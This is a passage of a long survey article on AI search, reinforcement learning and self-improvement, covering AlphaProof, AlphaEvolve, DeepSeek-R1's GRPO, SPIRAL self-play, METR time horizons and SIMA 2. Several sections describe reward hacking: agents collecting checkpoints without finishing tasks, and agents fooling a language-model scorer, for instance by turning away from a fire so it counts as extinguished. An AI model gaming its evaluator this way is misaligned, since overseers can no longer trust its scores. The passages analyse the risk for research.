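Unlike SAGA's written notes, test-time learning changes the model's weights during use. It is still far from continual learning. The copy trains for one problem or one batch of problems, and Hubert and colleagues describe no way of returning what it learns to the general model, so the next hard problem starts from the same weights. In Wieser's 2025 thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Justin Asher suggested that using test-time learning with large language models would be a step toward continuous learning, once there is enough computing power.

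### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze the system before the organisers released the problems. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the combined score as 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs.

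Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time learning for each problem it solved.

AlphaProof also had help from experts, who translated the problems into Lean by hand. However, when the team tried DeepMind's translation system separately, it was able to translate the three problems that AlphaProof solved. One of the combinatorics problems was so hard to express in Lean that the experts had not succeeded by the end of the first day.

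Several problems required finding an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as proving it. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers for one problem and 98 per cent for another, but only 7 per cent for the hardest. Gemini could guess because AlphaProof still had to prove whichever answer survived.

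### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose complete programs, rather than training a network to propose steps. DeepMind introduced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which scores each program automatically. The system keeps a population of programs. Gemini writes altered versions of some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. The loop doesn't train the language model, and it needs no value function because the evaluator can score every program directly.

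The Decoder highlights AlphaEvolve's work on the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size. Finding a better arrangement is hard, but an evaluator only has to check for overlaps and count the spheres.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results. AlphaEvolve's achievement was to obtain such results in many areas with the same method.

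An automatic evaluator still needs human judgement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the first results.

### Deep Think and the need for a tree

For the 2025 IMO, DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several solutions in parallel and can combine them before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, within the contestants' time limit. Willison (2025) notes that an OpenAI model achieved the same score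 on the same five problems.

DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and proofs, along with a collection of good solutions and some general advice on IMO problems. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct, but did not examine the model or how DeepMind had run it. Luong and Lockhart do not report how much compute the parallel attempts used.

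The result shows that a system can reach gold-medal level without a formal proof checker, and apparently without an explicit tree search like AlphaZero's. But the problems were different and Gemini had improved in the meantime, so the result doesn't show that AlphaProof's method is worse. A reader in Wieser's thread asked whether DeepMind had tried AlphaProof on the 2025 problems, but nobody answered.

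Other systems that use Lean also suggest that tree search is optional. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with Monte Carlo tree search and a component that reasons in ordinary language. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to call tools itself, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a model that writes whole proofs at once and learns from Lean's feedback.

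Until mid-2025, results seemed to favour tree search. In Hubert and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that mixes explanations with formal proof, solved 5.3 per cent of the Putnam problems, while AlphaProof solved 27.9 per cent with two TPU-minutes per problem. The two systems differed in much more than search, so the gap was weak evidence for tree search. Later results indicate that a strong model can do without tree search if it can make many attempts, check them and revise. Tree search probably helps most when the network is small and the checker is exact, as in AlphaProof.

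### The dependence on a verifier

AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve can't work without an automatic check. Deep Think wrote its proofs without one, but its extra training needed some basis for rewards, and Luong and Lockhart do not explain how DeepMind judged the proofs used in that training. One alternative to Lean is a model trained to verify proofs. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a system that combines such a verifier with evolutionary search and scored above the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO problems. A trained verifier can assess proofs in ordinary language, but it can also be wrong, and a search over thousands of attempts tends to select proofs that it wrongly accepts.

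Lean can confirm that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question someone wanted to answer. Translation mistakes that did little harm in training would therefore have mattered at the Olympiad, where a correct proof of the wrong statement would have earned nothing.

A reliable checker also doesn't guarantee success. Lean checks proofs in combinatorics and number theory equally well, but even with 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved only 20.3 per cent of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7 per cent in number theory. The poorer translations in combinatorics may have given AlphaProof less useful practice, although the problems may also be harder for it in other ways.

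Most long-horizon tasks, including diplomacy, have no quick way to check whether a solution works. A company considering a merger could ask a language model for 100,000 variants of the deal, but it could not find out how each would turn out. In much of science, a single test takes weeks in a laboratory. A simulation is sometimes quicker, but the search then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

Mathematical research often requires new concepts, while competition problems rely on a fixed set of known ones. Lean can check a proof about a new concept, but not whether the concept is worth studying. Hubert and colleagues regard giving AI mathematical taste as an open question.

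## Reinforcement learning and self-play on language models

AlphaProof builds a search tree for every problem it attempts, but the language models that companies release as chatbots and coding agents usually don't. Their developers combine the two approaches during training, by taking a pretrained model and training it further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The released model then reasons in writing and acts without a separate planner.

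The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and asked it to write out its reasoning before its answer. A program compared the answer with the known solution or ran the code on test cases. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format, but none for the content of its reasoning. DeepSeek also skipped the usual step of first training the model on worked solutions, because the team suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Silver and colleagues had made a similar argument for AlphaGo Zero.

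### Group-relative training

The training method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two succeed and receive a reward of 1, and six fail and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers that of every token in the failed ones, in proportion to the advantages.

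| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

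Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how far a single update can change the probability of an attempt, and the other adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. This penalty resembles the one that kept Cicero's predictions close to human habits, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold the model to its starting point for long.

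An older method, PPO, trains a second network as a value function. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which takes less compute and avoids the bias a learned value function can have. But this average only estimates the model's chance of success at the start of a question. It doesn't measure how well a half-finished solution is going, whereas AlphaZero's value function evaluates every position.

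In each training step, DeepSeek's model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps it made about 5.3 million attempts, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Generating several answers and taking the most common one raised this to 86.7 per cent.

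The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It began to check its own steps, write "wait" and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. This works partly like a tree search, since the model can abandon one line of reasoning and start another. MAV, the chess model, learned to write out its search from trees that Stockfish had built, whereas DeepSeek's model learned to reason this way because answers that did so were more often correct.

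All of this depends on pretraining. If the model solves a question 15.6 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one success. A network with random weights would produce gibberish, so every attempt would fail and it would have no successes to learn from. Knowledge from human text determines which attempts the model makes, just as the prior in AlphaZero guides which moves its search explores.

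*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper recorded two failed early attempts, one of which was a Monte Carlo tree search inspired by AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek struggled to train a value function good enough to guide the search.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model from this first experiment, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered general helpfulness and safety. No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so the team trained another network on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers to do the scoring. They used these scores only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training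 with them led to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

### Long tasks with a single reward

GRPO works well for a mathematics problem that the model can finish in one answer. An agent that must take a hundred actions before anyone knows whether it succeeded is much harder to train. Suppose it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt:

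| Steps in the task | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 16 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.06% |

At 200 steps, every attempt fails in nearly every group, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so their chances of success fall more slowly, but the problem remains. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards questions that no attempt solves. This saves computation, but the model still can't learn to solve those questions.

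Even a successful attempt gives little information about which steps mattered. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) explains that GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the agent wrote during an attempt. If the agent wastes 30 steps and then succeeds, training reinforces the wasted steps too. If it makes one mistake after 99 good steps and the attempt fails, training discourages all 100. These errors average out over enough attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts. This was less of a problem for AlphaGo Zero because its search produced a separate target for each move.

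Intermediate rewards help with both problems. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints worth 0.1 each, and all eight attempts fail, but two reach the first checkpoint. The mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so those two attempts get advantages of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. Two complete successes would produce the same advantages. Once the agent reaches the first checkpoint reliably, the second begins to separate better attempts from worse ones.

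However, someone has to choose the checkpoints, and an agent may learn to collect them without finishing the task. In Freeciv, for example, a reward for the current score would train an agent to fall into scoreboard traps. A neural network could score each step instead, but DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning tasks because it had found such scorers vulnerable to reward hacking. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* rewards each step for resembling an expert's, which requires expert solutions.

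Yuan and colleagues left the reward unchanged and gave the agent more information. They used SciWorld, a set of text-based elementary science experiments, with at most 15 steps per attempt. In the first half of training, the agent sometimes received hints during its first few steps, such as which room to enter. In the second half, it sometimes received progress reports instead. They then tested it on new tasks without hints or progress reports.

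The small language model Qwen3-4B succeeded on 3.9 per cent of the SciWorld tasks before training. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 28.9 per cent, and GRPO with the extra information to 34.4 per cent. Across two models, three training algorithms and two sets of tasks, the extra information added an average of 2.8 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues reported the best score from each run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Some scores also fell. One model's score dropped from 41 to 34 per cent on requests that left out essential information, perhaps because training with hints had made it too ready to act when it should have asked a question.

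### Self-play on small games

Self-play avoids the problem of groups that always fail, because a player facing an equal opponent wins about half the time. It also needs no collection of problems with known answers. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. In all three, one player's gain is the other's loss. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game.

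These games are not equally fair to both sides. The first player in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so a win by the first player deserves less credit. SPIRAL keeps a separate running average for each game and each side:

advantage = result − average result for that side in that game

If the first player's results average 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its performance on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

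Liu and colleagues tested whether playing these games improved the models' performance on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, that the models had not trained on. They compared self-play with training the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
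| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against opponents other than its own copy. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. This is a useful control because other researchers had found that even meaningless rewards can improve some models by bringing out abilities they already have. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its benchmark scores stopped improving sooner than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The higher win rate could equally reflect better play, so the benchmark scores are the stronger evidence for this conclusion.

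### Whether strategy transfers

Self-play improved the models' mathematics scores, but the gains may have little to do with strategy. The three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had received further training gained at most 2. Before the game training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random moves at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, so it may often have failed to give a legal answer. Some of its gain was probably the general ability to reason through a question and answer in the required form. Across six games, an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6 per cent of its matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash, almost as high a share as the self-play model's 59.5 per cent.

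Liu and colleagues argue that particular habits of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. The same habits appeared in both settings, but these figures do not show that playing the games caused them to appear in mathematics. Self-play may not be necessary for the improvement in mathematics, since they cite an earlier experiment, ViGaL, in which single-player visual games also produced one.

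Some skills transferred between games. The model trained only on Kuhn poker won 91.7 per cent of its games of Pig Dice, another game of chance, against models trained on the other two games. However, all three models beat Gemini-2.0-Flash at Pig Dice more than 97 per cent of the time, so the transferred skill may be narrow and matter only between closely matched models.

None of these experiments tests long-term strategy. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, and Kuhn poker is even shorter. A model could learn from such games to consider cases and compare outcomes without learning to protect an investment for 100 turns. A better test would be to train a model on long games such as Civilization and measure whether it then manages an unrelated long project better.

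### How long a task agents can complete

Reinforcement learning has helped most where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. The best-known measure of progress on longer tasks, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also relies mainly on automatically scored software tasks.

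METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls with length. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance at a 4-hour task and a 20 per cent chance at a 64-hour task.

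In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, the new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either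 direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR announced updated tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

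Agents also do less well on the everyday work of AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

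Part of this gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each project. Someone who knows the field well might be up to ten times faster, which would cut a 16-hour task to less than two hours, close to OpenAI's results at 50 per cent success. The choice of people can't explain the whole gap, because Naam finds a larger one at 80 per cent success, about 33-fold, when he extrapolates METR's trend to current models. Real work is also less clearly specified than METR's tasks and harder to score.

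### Why a time horizon is not planning depth

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent can complete such a task without planning 16 hours ahead. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The agent can make a change, run the program, read the error and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. These abilities are valuable in a long task, but they differ from choosing a move because of what it will make possible a hundred moves later. A Civilization player who builds in the wrong place may not find out for 50 turns, and can't undo the choice.

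METR excludes long tasks that are only collections of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. The horizon is therefore some evidence of how well a model can keep a single piece of work coherent, which CivBench's agents often failed to do with their plans.

The measure also doesn't require continual learning. METR's six attempts at each task are independent, so the agent starts the sixth with no memory of the first five. A person who had already done the task five times would be much faster. A frozen model could therefore reach a horizon of several weeks without learning anything from one project to the next.

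## SIMA 2: a Gemini model trained to act in games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, a version of Gemini that plays video games and can train on recordings of its own attempts. The agent is probably the closest published attempt at a single network that has broad knowledge and also learns from its own play. Most of its tasks are short, such as picking up sticks or opening a menu, so the results are better evidence about learning than about long-term strategy.

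SIMA 2's predecessor, SIMA 1, could follow simple instructions such as "Go to the campfire", but its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay training data. SIMA 2 starts with what Gemini has learned. It receives an instruction and a stream of video frames, and writes text that an ordinary program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write private reasoning or reply to the user. Like a human player, it has no access to the game's internal data.

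### Training in three stages

The team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model, because games keep running while the model computes its next action. They first trained it to imitate people, using recordings of participants' screens and controls as they played. Some players described their recordings afterwards, so the descriptions may not match what they were trying to do at the time. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so each instruction came before the actions it caused.

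Training only on key presses and mouse movements could have erased much of Gemini's knowledge. The team therefore used a form of replay, mixing the gameplay data with some of Gemini's pretraining data, and reports that this was crucial for preserving the model's reasoning, vision and conversational abilities.

The recordings show what people did but not what they were thinking. To link reasoning to action, the team selected a fairly small number of good recordings and had the larger Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fitted each scene, producing what it calls bridge data. After this training, when a user tells SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it works out that this means the red house and walks there. Like the intents that Meta added to Cicero's training messages, the reasoning in the bridge data is a guess made afterwards about why someone acted.

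The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent succeeded. Participants suggested many of the tasks while exploring from random points in a game. The team found more by running the checking programs on recordings of human play to identify when a player had achieved a goal, then pairing that moment with a nearby saved state. It removed tasks that people could not finish within the time limit.

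Commercial games seldom let outside software read their internal state, so the team mostly evaluated the agent in them with programs that read on-screen text, such as pop-up messages and menus. These programs can only detect outcomes shown on screen. For other tasks, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

### Gemini Pro as a slower planner

Gemini Pro reasons better than Flash-Lite but is too slow to control a game directly. The SIMA Team also tried having Pro plan while SIMA 2 acts. At regular intervals, Pro reviews the recent video and gives SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language. Pro also writes a summary for its next run, so the system can keep track of events that no longer fit in the context.

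In one demonstration, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram. Pro had to read the diagram, break it into steps and keep track of which ones were complete. In another demonstration, a user told the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction, and it kept doing so over a series of them.

SAGA divided its work in Freeciv in a similar way. Pro can send any instruction SIMA 2 can interpret, whereas Cicero's planner could send its language model only lists of moves. The team reports only selected demonstrations of this arrangement, without success rates, so it is unclear how much Pro adds.

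### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

Without gameplay training, Gemini could hardly play at all, which suggests that knowing about a game is not enough to play it. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 per cent of the automatically checked tasks and Pro on 7.0 per cent, even after the team had worked hard on the prompts. The tasks came from the ten environments used to train SIMA 2, which were three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim.

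SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to matching experienced players. The gap is small partly because the players had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. The players often failed because they were not yet paying attention or their connection was slow. They did better without the limits, particularly in combat. SIMA 2 nearly matched them at interacting with and managing objects but was further behind in combat and gathering resources.

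The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, and Minecraft. The Minecraft test covered 50 categories of fighting, mining and crafting tasks, each with 15 starting conditions. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the categories, while SIMA 1 completed tasks in two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft probably helped, since the internet is full of material about the game. Much less had been written about ASKA, yet SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points there too. The two agents differ in their training as well as their knowledge, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. SIMA 2's ability to follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin is clearer evidence of that effect, because all of its gameplay training was in English. It also chops down a tree when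 a user sends it emojis of an axe and a tree.

To put the scores in context, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19 per cent of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent on 25 ASKA tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned the controls and surroundings within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners.

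The SIMA Team warns against reading much into a direct comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agents tended to explore badly. The human figure of 19 per cent is also a success rate, whereas SIMA 2's 26 categories presumably include any in which it succeeded even once. The two numbers therefore do not show that SIMA 2 did more than twice as well as the beginners.

### What the model forgot

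The team compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on three tests that have nothing to do with games. The figures are percentages of the original model's score:

| Test | Change after supervised training | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

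The paper does not give the original model's scores, but if it had scored 60 per cent in mathematics, for example, it would have fallen to about 45 per cent after supervised training and recovered to about 51 per cent after reinforcement learning.

The SIMA Team describes the losses as modest and says that reinforcement learning caused no significant further decline. But the loss in programming doubled, and the loss in science grew by about three points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since an AIME contest has only 15 questions. The paper gives no margins of error.

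A loss of nearly a fifth in science matters little for a video game companion, but it would matter a great deal for a general assistant, and more still if it happened repeatedly. If each new game reduced the model's remaining ability in mathematics by 15 per cent, it would have 44 per cent left after five games. Nobody has shown that the losses would accumulate this way, but the team does not report these tests for the versions of SIMA 2 that went on to train on their own play.

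### Ways to limit forgetting

SIMA 2 protects Gemini's existing abilities mainly by mixing old data into the training. The effect is hard to judge because the paper reports no results for a version trained without that data. But it cites experiments on similar models in which training on actions alone destroyed the ability to converse, so the mixture probably prevented much larger losses. Google could use this method because it has Gemini's pretraining data.

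SIMA 2 may also benefit from writing its actions as structured text instead of choosing from a special set of action symbols, because this keeps the new task closer to what the network already does. Hancock and colleagues, whose 2025 work the SIMA Team cites, also propose expressing actions as language to avoid catastrophic forgetting.

Han, Song and Park reduced forgetting without any old data by changing how a model learns rare tokens. But they tested this on text, which is much closer to a model's original training than a stream of key presses is.

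Developers can also avoid the problem by not training some of the weights on games. When Gemini Pro plans and SIMA 2 acts, game training can't damage Pro's reasoning because Pro doesn't receive any. But Pro also doesn't learn from the games, except through its written summary.

### Learning from tasks it sets itself

Reinforcement learning on checked tasks requires people to propose tasks and write checking programs for every new game, so the SIMA Team gave both jobs to Gemini. One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve in its current situation. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

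The team first tested this in ASKA on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

The comparison with people is weaker than it appears, because Gemini scored both the people and SIMA 2, and SIMA 2 had trained to raise those same scores. A person who wandered a little before picking the berries would lose points for unnecessary actions, even if they were no worse at the game.

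In the full version of the experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks. It concentrated on skills needed to advance in the game and gave the agent more practice where it was weak. This practice taught SIMA 2 to use ASKA's crafting menu, which it initially struggled with because the menu differs from those in its training games. When a person then gave the trained agent instructions for advancing through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of improvement than Gemini's scores, because building a shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment. The agent had learned skills, but the person supplied the strategy in this test.

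### Practice in generated worlds

A commercial game gives SIMA 2 only one world to train in. Genie 3, a world model also built by DeepMind, can generate new ones from a short description or an image, producing each view in real time as the player moves. SIMA 2 moves around inside these worlds and trains on what happened, rather than using Genie 3 to search ahead as MuZero does with its own model.

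The team had SIMA 2 practise in realistic city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural landscapes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. It had therefore learned something general enough to help outside the city scenes.

These were mostly navigation tasks, and Gemini again scored them. Genie 3 also has no underlying rules for determining whether the agent succeeded. If it generates a door that opens when someone walks into it, the agent will learn to walk into doors. The error is stored in the agent's weights, so it remains when the agent moves to another world.

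### When the scorer is wrong

AlphaProof could train on its own attempts because Lean never accepts an invalid proof. Gemini's scores are less reliable. The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings, but does not report how often Gemini scores wrongly.

Even a fairly accurate scorer can cause problems when success is rare. Suppose that it accepts 90 per cent of real successes and also 10 per cent of failures, and that the agent trains only on accepted attempts:

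| Attempts that really succeed | Attempts the scorer accepts | Real successes among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |

Nine in ten of the agent's training examples are good when it already succeeds half the time, but more than nine in ten of them are failures when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A flawed scorer is therefore least useful for skills the agent has barely begun to learn. Gemini reduces this problem for SIMA 2 by setting achievable tasks.

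The scorer's random mistakes may partly cancel out, because the wrongly accepted attempts fail in different ways. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the scorer counted a campfire as extinguished whenever it disappeared from view, the agent could earn high scores by turning away from the fire, and each round of training would make this more common. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that agents built on language models are especially able to exploit a judge that is also a language model. The judge's criteria are written in language, so the agent can meet their literal wording without solving the task. In SIMA 2, the task setter, the agent and the scorer are all versions of Gemini, so they may share blind spots.

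A similar method failed in another set of games. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Zelda titles. The agents could practise in the first game of each series but received no demonstrations, instructions or rewards. In one method, the open model Gemma-4-31B proposed tasks, attempted them and judged its own success. It then had to repeat each success from a slightly different starting position. A model trained to imitate the resulting recordings did worse than the agent without this training.

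Differences between the two experiments could explain the results. SIMA 2 had already learned to play from a large amount of human gameplay, whereas the Game Boy agent had to learn the controls and the games at the same time. Ashok and colleagues also found that leading models often misread the screen and failed to line themselves up with objects. A model that misreads the screen while playing may misread it the same way when judging its own play, and so count a failure as a success.

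### Rounds of retraining

SIMA 2's weights do not change while it plays. The agent collects a batch of experience, Gemini scores it, and the developers train a new version, which collects the next batch. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes this as training successive generations. AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar loop of play and training.

If SIMA 2 discovers during a session that a certain berry is poisonous, it can use this fact while it is still in the agent's context, which is short because the agent has to respond quickly. After that, it may eat the berry again until a later version has trained on the mistake. The human beginners in ASKA needed only two or three tasks to learn how the game worked.

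More frequent training would narrow this difference but leave less time to check each new version for forgetting or for tricks that fool the scorer. A network trained for a very long time may also become worse at learning new things. Continual backpropagation is designed to prevent this by resetting little-used parts of the network.

Written notes work much faster, since an agent can use them as soon as it has written them. Ashok and colleagues tried this as well. They rewarded an agent for reaching screens that looked unlike any it had already seen:

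reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier screen

The agent's most novel sequences often involved a game rule, such as how to enter a new area. A language model described these sequences and turned the lessons into a guide. The guides improved task completion by 22 per cent on some games but reduced it by 30 per cent in the worst case. A mistake in a guide can mislead the agent every time it reads the guide.

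Ashok and colleagues also had an agent play two fan-made Pokémon games from the beginning. The agent had several levels of planning and a memory for text and images, but it did not obtain its first Pokémon in either game. Leading models answered questions about the official game Pokémon Red almost perfectly, but got fewer than 30 per cent right when asked how to progress in the fan-made games. Some of the apparent skill of language models at well-known games may therefore come from text about those games in their training data.

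### Minecraft through code

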